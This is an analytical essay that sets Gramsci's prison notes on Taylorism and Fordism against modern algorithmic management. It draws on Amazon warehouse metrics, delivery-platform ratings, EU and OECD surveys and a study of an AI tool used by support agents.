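# Gramsci's "Americanism and Fordism" and the management of workers by algorithm

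## Gramsci's prison notes and the factory they describe

"Americanism and Fordism" is a set of notes that the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) wrote as a prisoner of Mussolini's government. The notes concern the factory methods that Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford had developed in the United States, and Gramsci kept returning to the question of what a method of work requires of the person who does it. His answer included obedience during working hours, but also what workers drank, whom they slept with and how they spent their pay. The same question now applies to software that assigns tasks to warehouse pickers and delivery drivers and times and scores their work. An employer who installs such software also needs people who can work under it, and one can check Gramsci's claims about how employers got such people in the 1920s against the new case.

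### A prisoner reading about Detroit

Gramsci grew up poor in Sardinia and came to Turin, the home of the carmaker FIAT, in 1911 on a university scholarship. He soon left the university because of bad health and politics. After the First World War he belonged to the group around the weekly *L'Ordine Nuovo* (The New Order), which pressed for factory councils through which workers would run the plants themselves. The councils took over production in September 1920, when workers occupied the factories. According to Quintin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith, who edited and translated Gramsci's *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971), FIAT's head, Giovanni Agnelli, then offered a scheme of co-operative management, which the workers turned down. The *L'Ordine Nuovo* group had also debated Taylor's system with some sympathy, and in prison Gramsci recalled that it had supported its own kind of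 "Americanism" in a form that workers could accept.

Police arrested Gramsci in the autumn of 1926, when he was 35, a member of parliament and general secretary of the Communist Party. At his trial in 1928, the prosecutor told the judge that they had to stop his brain from working for twenty years. Gramsci died at 46, leaving 2,848 handwritten pages of notebooks. He wrote with the prison censor in mind, so he called Marx "the founder of the philosophy of praxis" and referred to Trotsky by his first names.

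Maltese (2025), in *Taylorismo, fordismo ed elaborazione del «nuovo tipo umano»*, traces Gramsci's notes on America to 1929, when he named the subject in a letter and put it eleventh in the list of topics that opens his first notebook. He drafted most of the notes in 1930 and a few more in 1932. In the summer of 1934 he began to copy and rework them in a separate notebook, number 22, where only the opening note was new. The contents list of *Antonio Gramsci's Prison Notebooks* (2002) shows sixteen notes in it. They are not a treatise, and few of their pages deal with the factory floor itself. Several notes discuss Italian landowners, savers and Fascist economic policy, and one attacks a literary quarrel about town and country. In a note ostensibly about Marx, Gramsci warned against treating an author's unfinished papers as if the author had approved them for print, and Hoare and Nowell Smith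 think the warning applies at least as much to Gramsci himself.

Gramsci never saw an American factory. He relied on books, and Maltese lists the main ones: two by Ford and his co-author Samuel Crowther, in French translation; André Philip's 1929 study of American labour; and works by the French writers Lucien Romier and André Siegfried. He also read *Babbitt*, Sinclair Lewis's satire of a Midwestern businessman. He was therefore drawing on an employer's account of his own success and on European observers of the boom years, which were over by the time he revised the notes. In the 1934 text he added in brackets that one of his judgements held only until the crash of 1929. He also knew that his evidence was thin in places, and remarked that nobody seemed to have done systematic research on whether Ford's wages were high for the effort they required.

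### Pig iron and the moving line

Taylorism, or scientific management, is a way of organising work in which managers study a task, time its parts, fix one best way of doing it and take the planning away from the workers. Taylor came to it through a conflict with machinists at the Midvale Steel Company, where he was a gang boss around 1880. The machinists had agreed among themselves how fast each job should go, at about a third of what he considered a good day's work. He admitted that their combined knowledge and skill was ten times his own, which made it hard to argue with them. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, told managers to collect this knowledge and reduce it to rules. Each man would then receive written instructions, usually a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

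Taylor's favourite example is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania. About 75 men carried 92-pound bars of iron, called pigs, up a plank into railway cars, and each man loaded an average of 12½ long tons a day. Taylor and his assistants concluded that a first-class man ought to load 47 or 48. They watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four strong men, asked about their character, habits and ambition, and chose one whom Taylor calls Schmidt, a careful saver who was building himself a house before and after work. They offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he did exactly what he was told and did not talk back. The next day a man with a watch stood over him and told him when to lift, walk and sit down, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons.

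Taylor controlled when Schmidt rested as well as when he lifted, because he thought an eager man left to himself would have worn himself out before noon. Taylor's mathematician, Carl Barth, had worked out from earlier experiments that a man handling full pigs of iron could be under load for only 43 per cent of the day, or 58 per cent with half-pigs.

Schmidt's output rose to 3.8 times its old level and his pay to 1.6 times, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. Taylor also reports that only one man in eight in the gang could physically keep up the new pace. The method depended on finding such a man, whom Taylor compares, with open contempt, to an ox.

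Taylor's story is better evidence of what he wanted from a worker than of how much a worker can lift, because it is doubtful how much of it happened as he told it. Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker* notes that he repeated the story for years and printed it in "considerably embroidered form". In 1974, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni established that Schmidt was a real labourer, Henry Noll, and that Taylor had drawn far broader conclusions than his data allowed.

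Taylor wrote that pig-iron handling is so crude that one could train an intelligent gorilla to do it better than any man. Gramsci shortened this to the "trained gorilla" and read it as a brutally frank statement of American industry's aim, which was to develop the worker's automatic and mechanical side as far as possible. That meant breaking what Gramsci called the old psycho-physical nexus, in which skilled work used a worker's intelligence, imagination and initiative as well as his hands. This reads too much into the gorilla sentence, which is about one very simple job, but it fits Taylor's more general claims a few lines later very well. There he says that in almost all the mechanical trades the man best suited to the work is incapable of understanding the science behind it, and that planning and doing call for different types of men.

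Ford did away with the man who timed workers with a watch. In *My Life and Work*, Ford and Crowther (1922) date the first moving assembly line to about April 1913 and say that the idea came from the overhead trolleys on which Chicago meat packers moved carcasses. Ford's engineers tried it on the flywheel magneto, a part of the ignition. One man had needed about 20 minutes to build a whole magneto. Splitting the job into 29 operations along a line cut the time to 13 minutes and 10 seconds. Raising the line by 8 inches, to spare the men's backs, cut it to 7 minutes, and adjusting the speed cut it to 5. The time to assemble a chassis fell from nearly 12.5 hours to 1 hour and 33 minutes.

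The engineers set the speed of the magneto line by trial. Sixty inches a minute was too fast and eighteen too slow, so they settled on forty-four. Ford explains that a worker must have every second he needs and not one more. Nobody had to tell the men when to lift or walk, because the next part was already arriving. Ford lists among the results a "reduction of the necessity for thought on the part of the worker". Most newcomers learned their jobs within hours or days. He denied that he had taken skill out of the work and said he had moved it into planning, management and toolmaking, which is broadly what Taylor had recommended.

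Gramsci treats Fordism as this assembly line together with the wages and way of life that Ford promoted to sustain it, including the inspectors he sent to workers' homes.

### Americanism, force and consent

Americanism, a broader term still, is Gramsci's name for a society whose whole life is organised around rationalised industrial production, as he believed American life was coming to be. He thought the United States had an advantage that American writers overlooked, because few of its people lived off rents, sinecures and inherited land without any function in production. Italy had a great many such people. Much of Naples, he wrote, lived by serving landowners who spent their rural incomes in the city. Old Europe wanted Ford's efficiency but also wanted to keep these people, and Gramsci expected the combination to be ugly, with more compulsion than in America.

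Gramsci mentions race only in passing in these notes, which leaves a large gap in his account. Jackson points out in *Work, Americanism and Rationalisation in Gramsci's Prison Notebooks* that Gramsci took the link between scientific management and America as self-evident. The historians Elizabeth Esch and David Roediger have argued that the link originated in the way American employers managed labour by race, under slavery and after.

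Gramsci used his best-known idea, hegemony, to explain how American employers got their way. Hegemony is rule that rests on the consent of the ruled, with force in reserve. Elsewhere in the notebooks he contrasts a class that leads with one that merely dominates because it has only coercion left. In the notes on America, he describes the force as the destruction of trade unions organised by territory, and the persuasion as high wages, social benefits and very skilful propaganda. Because employers supplied most of this themselves, the system needed few professional politicians or ideologues to win people over, and Gramsci concluded that in America hegemony "is born in the factory".

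Later in the same note he writes that "the fundamental question of hegemony has not yet been posed" there. He does not reconcile the two statements. Perhaps he meant that American workers had so far accepted a wage and a routine, but that the new industry had not yet produced a culture or politics for them to accept or fight. If so, the famous phrase describes a beginning, and one should be careful about how much to conclude from it.

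Coercion and consent sometimes overlap in these notes. Gramsci observes that puritan moral campaigns give "an external form of persuasion and consent to the intrinsic use of force". He also allows that people can coerce themselves, through self-discipline. He classes high wages as persuasion, though they also work as a threat, since an employer who grants them can withdraw them.

### Management by software

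Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, evaluate and reward work and to discipline workers, or to help managers do so. The term goes back to *Working with Machines* (2015), in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied drivers for Uber and Lyft, ride-hailing companies whose apps matched drivers with passengers and tracked their ratings. Electronic monitoring is narrower and covers only the automatic recording of what workers do. A scanner that logs every parcel a worker handles is monitoring, even if a supervisor reads the log at the end of the week. It becomes part of algorithmic management when software compares the log with a target and sends the worker a warning, or picks the next task. The man with the watch at Bethlehem both monitored workers and managed them.

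Gramsci knew nothing about computers, so every application of his notes to them is someone else's inference. Five of his claims are specific enough to be worth applying to computers.

Gramsci's broadest claim is that a new method of production needs a new type of worker. He wrote that industrial life demands a general apprenticeship, in which people adapt body and mind to particular conditions of work, food, housing and custom. This adaptation does not come naturally, and he called the American attempt to produce it the biggest collective effort yet to create "a new type of worker and of man". He also expected that effort to discard part of the old working class. His claim would look weaker if employers could hire people largely as they are and replace them when they tire.

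Despite the gorilla passage, Gramsci argues that mechanical work frees the mind, provided the movements become automatic. His evidence is the printing trades. A good compositor has to ignore the meaning of the text he is setting, which is very hard to learn, but once he can make the movements without thinking, his brain is free for other things, as it is when he walks. The worker on the line may therefore think more than before, and if he notices that his employer is trying to turn him into a gorilla, his thoughts may be "far from conformist".

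Gramsci expected high wages, by contrast, to disappear. They compensated workers for unusually strenuous work, and firms like Ford's could afford them because they had adopted the new methods first. Once competitors had copied the methods and the new type of worker was common, the monopoly profits would end and unemployment would keep workers in their jobs at lower wages.

This report treats the claim that hegemony is born in the factory as a question of whether the organisation of the work and the pay can produce workers' consent, or whether somebody outside the factory has to supply it.

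Last, Gramsci thought the method could be made rational, meaning that it could and should spread to industry in general rather than be fought by unions and legislators as a malignant growth. Maltese shows that Gramsci left the question open in his 1932 draft and answered it only in the revision, where he wrote that it seems possible to reply that Ford's method is rational. He put "razionale" in quotation marks, which the English translation drops, and he qualified the answer heavily. Social conditions and people's habits would have to change first, over a long period, and coercion alone could not change them. In another note he says that the balance employers imposed on their workers from outside could become an inner one only if the worker himself proposed it, in "a new form of society".

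## How software measures, scores and directs workers

Amazon times the people in its warehouses with barcode scanners, which they carry or work beside all day, whereas at Bethlehem a man with a watch timed one labourer at a time. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives an unusually close account of Amazon's system as workers see it. Cheon spent two years from September 2020 studying workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where the company stores, picks and packs orders. She read three online communities that the workers run and interviewed 16 members, from 16 centres in 12 American states. Because she interviewed no managers and did her research from outside the buildings, the account describes what happens to workers better than it describes what Amazon's software computes.

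### One shift, scan by scan

A shift begins when the worker scans the barcode on the back of her badge at a workstation or with a handheld scanner. The scan logs her in and links everything the device records afterward to her. A Canadian worker quoted in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* calls the first scan of the day the "fast start".

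After that, almost every step needs a scan. A picker, who fetches ordered goods from the shelves, scans the container she is filling, then the shelf location, then the item. A stower, who fills the shelves, scans an item and then the place where it goes. Each scan records the worker, time, place, item and action in a log. Amazon would need much of this log even if it timed no one, because the online inventory customers order from has to match what is on the shelves. Timing workers from the same log presumably costs little extra. One worker who had helped with the data told Cheon and Erickson it could show that people picking from a particular aisle were 10 per cent slower than others.

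The software computes three main figures from the log. The rate is the number of units a worker completes in an hour, takt time is the average time she takes per unit, and time off task is time in which the system records no countable activity by her. Many workstations show the rate on a screen. One worker watched it go up and down all day and thought it was not very accurate.

Workers in the online communities wrote that a new picker has to pick over 200 units an hour, and that managers expect 420 in peak season, or one every eight or nine seconds. Cheon and Erickson took both figures from these discussions, not from their interviews, so the figures are best read as what workers tell one another. Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses gave similar figures to the US Senate's labour committee (HELP). They said they had to make up to 450 picks or stow up to 350 items an hour. The figure was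 600 on one packing machine.

A gap between scans counts as time off task after a few minutes. The workers Cheon interviewed disagreed about whether the limit was two minutes or as many as five. A manager may then ask the worker to explain the gap, which one worker called bridging the dead time. Some gaps are not caused by the worker, since scanners log people out without warning and conveyor belts stop. The manager may accept the explanation or give the worker a verbal warning. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained time in the record meant instant dismissal.

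Under internal guidance from Amazon (2023), which the British campaign group Foxglove posted online, every manager uses the time-off-task tool towards the end of each shift to find the "top offender" and talks to that person on the floor. If there was a real obstacle, such as a fault in the tracking, the manager can deduct the time and go on to the next-highest name. If the total would lead to a final written warning or dismissal, the manager has to involve the human resources department, and the worker writes a statement. A person therefore makes the decision, but the software's ranking determines whom the manager questions, and someone tops that ranking even when everyone on the shift has worked hard.

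The outcome of the conversation depends a good deal on the people involved. The system once recorded an hour of one interviewee's work as a break, and she thought she avoided trouble because she was on decent terms with her managers. Managers can also edit the records. One worker said managers hid hours in the system to raise the volume of goods handled per hour worked, a figure on which their own superiors judged them.

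All this applies to receiving, stowing, picking and packing, which Amazon's workers call direct labour. Indirect labour, such as restocking stations, clearing away empty containers or training newcomers, produces few scans or none. Somebody has to enter a code by hand to account for the time, and without the code a worker who spends the morning teaching looks idle. The rate therefore measures only the scanned part of the job. Some workers don't know at first that they are being tracked. One found out in his first week, when managers told him how many packages he had done and he wondered how they knew.

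### What counts as an hour

The rate is the number of scans divided by the hours worked, and most disputes about it concern which hours to count. In an invented example, a stower makes 2,430 scans in a nine-hour shift, against a target of 280 an hour. Her scanner recorded nothing for 25 minutes, 15 of them during a break and 10 while a conveyor was down. Her rate is 270 an hour if the whole shift counts, about 278 if the break is excluded, and about 283 if the conveyor stoppage is excluded too.

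| Time counted as work | Minutes | Scans per hour | Against a target of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | 540 | 270 | Below |
| The shift without the stoppage | 530 | 275 | Below |
| The shift without the break | 525 | 278 | Below |
| The shift without either | 515 | 283 | Above |

The stower does the same work in every row. She passes if someone excludes a little over 19 minutes from the calculation and fails otherwise, so whoever defines working time or approves the exceptions decides the result.

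Workers described similar cases in interviews. One picker told Cheon and Erickson that a 15-minute break counts towards the rate, so workers have to make up the time later in the day. At 280 scans an hour, that would be 70 extra scans. This is one person's account and may not hold at every site. The same picker said that at a previous warehouse, 99.6 per cent of the expected rate counted as underperformance unless the manager thought there was an excuse. Another worker complained that a stopped conveyor lowered her figures although she could do nothing about it. Workers also have tricks for raising their rate without working faster.

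Taylor's target for loading pig iron, by contrast, already allowed for rest.

### What Amazon says about its targets

Amazon denies that it has quotas. In statements collected by the Senate HELP Committee, the company called quotas a misconception in 2022, said in 2023 that it did not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets, and said in June 2024 that it had no "fixed quotas". But in a January 2020 letter to members of Congress, Amazon had described its "target performance expectations" in detail. The committee called the later denials word games and cited hundreds of workers who said they had to meet speed requirements and faced discipline if they fell short.

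The committee and Amazon partly mean different things by a quota. The committee accepts that very little about the requirement is fixed. It varies with the age and size of the building, the season and the number of people on shift, and it can change for the same job in the same place. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024) reports Amazon's position that it compares workers with their peers and applies flexible expectations that allow for experience and safety. A standard set by other workers' performance rises when they speed up, so it may not be a quota in Amazon's sense. The difference is slight to someone who gets a warning for falling below the standard, except that a fixed number would have told her in advance how fast to work. By July 2024, five US states had passed laws that limit such requirements and oblige companies to disclose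 them.

According to *Amazon Warehouse Associates*, a leaflet from the workers' advocacy group Make the Road New York, Amazon stopped giving workers feedback on their rates in July 2020, during the pandemic, and also stopped disciplining them for time spent using the bathroom or cleaning their workstations. Cheon began reading the workers' posts two months later, and many of the posts and interviews describe pressure over rates, so the pause cannot have ended that pressure.

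Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Amazon began averaging time off task over a longer period in June 2021. Amazon said the change would give "more signal and less noise" and bring conversations back to the measure's purpose of finding and fixing operational problems. A longer average reduces the effect of one bad hour, but the guidance that Foxglove posted in 2023 has managers looking for a top offender on every shift, which is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The Senate committee's 2024 report still listed rate, takt time and idle time among the measures Amazon used to judge its workers.

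### Cameras in vans and scores in apps

Most of the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels work for small contracting firms. Since 2021 Amazon has had cameras installed in their vans to film the road and the driver. Software identifies events in the footage, such as a missed stop sign, an unfastened seat belt, a glance at a phone or too short a gap to the car in front. For some events a recorded voice warns the driver at once. The events also count towards a safety score that the contracting firm sees.

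The camera system evaluates drivers' conduct, which introduces a kind of error that doesn't arise when the warehouse system counts units. A short gap to the car ahead can look the same in the record whether the driver closed it or another car cut in. The driver then needs a person to watch the clip and overrule the software, much as the stower needs a manager to exclude the ten minutes when the conveyor was down.

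Couriers and drivers who get their work through an app may never meet a manager. The app offers an order, and the courier accepts or declines it. His phone reports his location on the way to the restaurant and then to the customer, who rates him. The platform can use this data to calculate how many offers he accepts, how often he arrives on time and how customers rate him, and it can use the results to decide who gets the next order or a bonus. These figures don't record the reasons behind them, so a courier who declines 8 of 40 offers has an acceptance rate of 80 per cent whether he was being choosy or the road was flooded.

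*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) is a study of platform work in India, based on interviews with 16 workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services and 21 other people with a stake in the industry. One of the two researchers had worked for an Indian platform. The platforms track workers' locations and make them take selfies to prove they are the account holder. Workers reported being penalised for delays caused by traffic, and some lost most or all of a week's income to penalties. They also suspected that the apps favoured people who worked long hours or had just joined, but they could not check. Other interviewees described platforms shutting workers out of their accounts without a proper hearing.

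Most of the workers did not know the term "AI". They called the app their manager, but believed that people behind it were making the decisions. Kumar and Narayanan contrast this belief with the fact that software allocates the orders and manages performance. The workers were partly right, because people at the company choose the rules that the software applies. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common any of these complaints is, but these workers' beliefs show why a worker might struggle to say in a survey whether a machine or a human gives him his instructions.

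### Six things employers do with software

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research on such systems and sorted what employers can do with them into six functions: restricting, recommending, recording, rating, replacing and rewarding. They grouped these functions in pairs under three headings that the economist Richard Edwards had used in 1979 for older kinds of control.

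Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending choices without forcing them. An Amazon badge, for example, restricts a worker by unlocking only the devices and programs that belong to the worker's role. A recorded voice that tells a driver to slow down is a recommendation.

Employers use software to evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do. The records include scan logs and couriers' locations. A worker's rate of work becomes a rating when somebody compares it with a target, and customers also rate workers.

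Companies also use software to discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. A platform replaces a courier when it closes his account. On a much smaller scale, the warehouse software gives a picker's route to somebody else about five minutes after she logs out and leaves it. Rewards include bonuses, points and better assignments. Amazon's workers hardly mentioned rewards to Cheon and Erickson, and one proposed that the company start rewarding people for handling large and awkward items, which lower their rate.

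Kellogg and colleagues list six practices that employers can use, but few use all six. Taylor's gang bosses had used most of them without computers.

### How common it is

The two best surveys give very different impressions. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), surveyed mid-level managers at over 6,000 firms in six countries. According to the summary in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of American managers said that their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in Japan.

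In the other survey, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries by telephone about their own jobs in late 2024 and early 2025 (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*). The interviewers asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, did certain things that managers usually do.

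| What workers say happens automatically | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| A device allocates their working hours | 24% |
| A device allocates their tasks | 21% |
| They receive points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| They appear in a ranking with colleagues | 12% |
| They must follow instructions from a device | 10% |
| A low score could cancel their shifts | 7% |
| A device sets the speed of their work | 5% |
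| Customer ratings decide what work they get | 4% |

Much of the gap comes from the questions the surveys asked. The OECD counted a firm if it had any one of 15 tools, including software that records working time, even if nobody processes the data. Much of that is electronic monitoring rather than management. The OECD also counted a firm in full if it used the tool on only some of its staff. The Commission's figures were also higher when its researchers asked about monitoring alone, with 37 per cent of EU workers saying that a digital system tracked their working hours. Both surveys also depend on what respondents know, and some Amazon workers did not at first know that the company was timing them.

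A device sets the speed of work for 5 per cent of workers, the most relevant figure for a comparison with Ford's line. The share ranges from 1 per cent in Italy and Austria to 12 per cent in Poland. The system in Amazon's warehouses is therefore far from typical, at least in Europe. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) puts only 2 per cent of workers in the group subject to all the main types of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. However, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more algorithmic management among workers who use only a mobile device at work than in any other group they compared. They suggest that ordinary employers are adopting the delivery platforms' methods.

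In the United States, by contrast, more than three-quarters of managers in the OECD survey said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. The trade union body TUAC points out that 55 per cent of the American firms monitored workers' conversations, compared with 6 per cent of the European ones.

### Advising a manager or acting alone

According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, most current systems assist human managers and do not take decisions entirely by themselves, though they often make work more intense. This is only partly true of the warehouse, where the software assigns the next item and reassigns an abandoned route without anyone's approval, but only advises the manager who decides whether to issue a warning. It is therefore more useful to assess each function separately than to label a whole system automatic or not.

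The surveys suggest that this division is common. In the Commission's figures, automatic allocation of tasks is three times as common as shifts that a low score could cancel. In the six countries the OECD surveyed, 23 per cent of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14 per cent had tools to sanction poor performance. Still, a manager's approval may mean little. A manager responsible for the throughput of a whole floor has good reason to go along with a list that puts one name at the top.

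Employers mostly justify these systems by saying that they improve decisions. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, but those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The Indian platforms say that selfies and location tracking prevent fraud. *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, speaks of "unprecedented possibilities", asks for more transparency so that people will trust the technology, and says any new EU legislation should be carefully assessed first.

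These are employers' own judgements, and the OECD's figures for better decisions come from managers assessing their own decisions. The same managers were less confident about how the tools affect other people. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic.

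## Where algorithmic management differs from the assembly line

On an assembly line, the speed of the belt sets everyone's pace. Fast and slow workers on Ford's magneto line completed the same number of magnetos because the same magnetos passed them all. Nothing physical sets the pace of a picker who walks the aisles of an Amazon warehouse. She hurries because her scanner logs what she does and a manager may ask her about it.

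Her rate is an average, so in principle she has more freedom than Ford's men did. She could pick fast until ten o'clock and slowly for the rest of the morning. But the limit on time off task removes most of that freedom. At 280 scans an hour she makes one about every 13 seconds, so a gap of two minutes, the strictest limit that workers described to Cheon, is only about nine scans long. Together, the rate and the limit control how much she does in a shift and how unevenly she can do it, much like a belt with some slack in it.

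Some employers combine a conveyor belt with records of employees' work. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) mentions a warehouse where scanners on the conveyor checked that workers were inspecting hundreds of items an hour. Employers can also use records to speed up work that can't be done on a conveyor belt. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, adjusted the medicines of patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients.

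### Fixed and relative targets

Everyone on an assembly line can see its speed, which is the same for all of them. If v units pass each station in an hour, every worker's rate r equals v. With a fixed quota, the employer picks a rate Q, and a worker is safe if r ≥ Q, whatever her colleagues do. A relative target sets no such rate, and a worker is safe only if at least a share p of her group is slower than she is.

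Suppose that ten pickers have rates of 250, 260 and so on up to 340, and that the employer warns whoever is slowest, so p is 10 per cent. The table shows who gets a warning under each kind of target when pickers change their pace.

| Change of pace | New rate of the picker who began at 250 | Who gets a warning under a fixed quota of 255 | Who gets a warning if it goes to the slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
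| None | 250 | She does | She does |
| All ten speed up by 10 per cent | 275 | Nobody | She does |
| Only she speeds up by 10 per cent | 275 | Nobody | The picker at 260 |
| All ten slow down by 10 per cent | 225 | The four slowest | She does |

When all ten pickers work a tenth faster, the employer gets a tenth more work, but the same woman still gets the warning, because only the order of their rates counts and it hasn't changed. She can avoid the warning by speeding up alone, but then it goes to the picker at 260, who has done nothing different. Each picker therefore has a reason to go faster, even though none of them is any safer if they all do.

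If all ten workers instead agreed to slow down, no more of them would miss a relative target than before, but four would miss the fixed quota. Taylor's machinists at Midvale had such an agreement. An employer would presumably notice the drop in output, but could not detect it from the ranking.

A target set as a share of the group's average also changes when the group's speed does. In the example, the average is 295 and 85 per cent of it is just under 251, so the slowest picker misses the target both before and after everyone speeds up. But if all ten worked at similar speeds, they could all pass. A percentile rule is harsher because someone is always at the bottom, however small the differences.

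It is harder to establish which employers use relative targets. Amazon's managers look for a top offender on every shift, so colleagues' performance affects whom they talk to. But the manager can excuse the time, so this does not show that Amazon warns or dismisses people for their rank. The hourly figures workers quote to one another also sound like fixed quotas. Perhaps the company bases a quota on what a group has recently achieved and then keeps it fixed for a while. Workers who sped up would then face a higher quota later, but nobody would have to come last.

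Online platforms rank people more openly. Stark and Pais (2021), in *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy*, distinguish a rating, which measures someone against a standard, from a ranking, which places her above or below others. Platforms turn ratings into rankings. A seller whose rating stays the same can slip down the list because other sellers improve, and below a certain position customers may never see her. Stark and Pais cite research on an online platform for sex workers where the rankings changed daily and even hourly. The usual penalty for a low ranking is fewer customers, although some platforms also punish or exclude people for poor ratings.

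People who work through platforms often cannot see the standard they have to meet. Stark and Pais argue that platforms keep rewriting their terms and criteria, and that the resulting uncertainty is itself a means of control. They contrast this with the big factories of the mid-twentieth century, where a worker could use published wage scales and seniority rules to predict his next promotion. The contrast with Taylor's own time is less sharp because, as they concede, piece rates could then change capriciously.

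### A factory without a building

In 1802 the British Parliament defined a factory as buildings and premises where steam, water or other mechanical power drove machinery for making cloth. *The Hidden Labour of Digital Capitalism* (Pizzolato, 2024) contrasts this definition with a tradition, running from Adam Smith through Marx to Taylor, that identifies the factory with a system of divided labour, standard products and coordinated time, which a company can have without such premises.

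Altenried (2024), in *The Automation of Management and the Multiplication of Labor*, describes how little contact a food-delivery platform needs with its workers. For his research, he took a job as a bicycle courier with one in Berlin in 2019. At a small office, the company had the new couriers download the app and showed them a few slides. When they asked how to get shifts and make deliveries, they were told, "Just follow the app and you'll be fine." The company turned away only one applicant, who was visibly drunk and had no identification. The meeting took a little over an hour, and in the next six months the only people from the company Altenried met were other riders.

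Most of the others at the meeting had moved to Berlin from abroad, some very recently. Bastián, a Chilean rider whom Altenried interviewed, had already considered working for the delivery company Deliveroo before he left Chile, because the job required few papers and no German.

Crowdwork, in which a platform splits a large job into small online tasks for people anywhere, needs a common workplace even less. Daniel, a student in Berlin, wrote descriptions of curtains for an online shop between lectures or while his food was in the oven. Alexandra, in Romania, started at eight or nine in the evening, once her baby was asleep, and tried to work until midnight. The platform combines the work people do in these bits of spare time into a finished product, whereas Ford's assembly line depended on each man staying at his station.

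Altenried concludes that a "digital factory" of this sort, unlike a Fordist factory, does not need its workers to keep the same hours, work in the same place or share the same habits. This holds for crowdwork, but a warehouse picker still has to be in the building when her shift starts. Altenried thinks a weaker version of the argument applies to pickers, because software shortens their training. This lets many Amazon warehouses double their workforce in the weeks before Christmas and shrink it again afterward.

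Quick training and working at home for a distant employer both predate algorithmic management. Most of Ford's newcomers learned their jobs within hours or days, and Pizzolato compares crowdwork with the putting-out system of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, in which merchants sent materials to households and collected the finished goods. A platform spreads the work over a much larger area than those merchants did and divides it into much smaller pieces. It can also take on workers without a manager interviewing them, and direct them in languages that no manager speaks.

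### Customers who judge

At Bethlehem, the man with the watch judged Schmidt's work and answered to Taylor for it. App companies leave much of the judging to customers. Suppose three customers give a courier low ratings for late deliveries, each rating one delivery without knowing what will follow. The software combines the ratings and moves him down a list, and the app then offers him fewer orders. If he complains about the lost income, the company can reply that it only passes on what customers think, and nobody will admit to having made the decision.

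Stark and Pais centre their account on this difference. A foreman acts for the company and has to justify himself to a superior, whereas a customer rates the worker for her own reasons and answers to no one. The company benefits from her judgement without having appointed her. Drawing on other researchers' work, they describe how eBay refused to adjudicate sellers' reputations itself and set up a system for buyers to do it. Everyone could see the sellers' records, while buyers could keep theirs hidden.

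The company's excuse is weaker than it sounds, because its staff choose how much a bad rating counts and how low a score must be before a courier loses orders. They could publish those rules or have a person review the result. But a courier has more trouble finding someone to complain to than a man who thought Ford's line was running too fast, because that man knew somebody in the building had set the speed.

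### What happens to workers' knowledge

Taylor's managers had to turn what workers knew into written rules, which is slow and works badly for skills that people cannot put into words. Given enough records of good and bad work, a system that learns from examples can imitate the good work even if nobody has explained what makes it good.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a system at an American company that sells business software. Its technical-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered questions from small firms by online chat. The questions were often hard, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. An AI supplier further trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem. It gave extra weight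 to the chats of top performers. The tool read each conversation as it happened and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. Agents in the same team therefore got it at different times, which allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare them. They estimated the equation

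y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t, and AI_it is 1 once she had the tool and 0 before. The term δ_t absorbs whatever affected everyone that month, such as the tax season, α_i absorbs lasting differences between agents, X_it covers how long she had been in the job, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. The effect of the tool is β.

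The records covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool. Before adjusting for differences between agents, the tool appeared to add 0.47 solved problems an hour to an average of 1.97, or 24 per cent. After adjusting for those differences and for experience, the effect was 0.30, or 15 per cent. The adjustment matters because the agents who got the tool were already better than the others.

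Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, solving about 30 per cent more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

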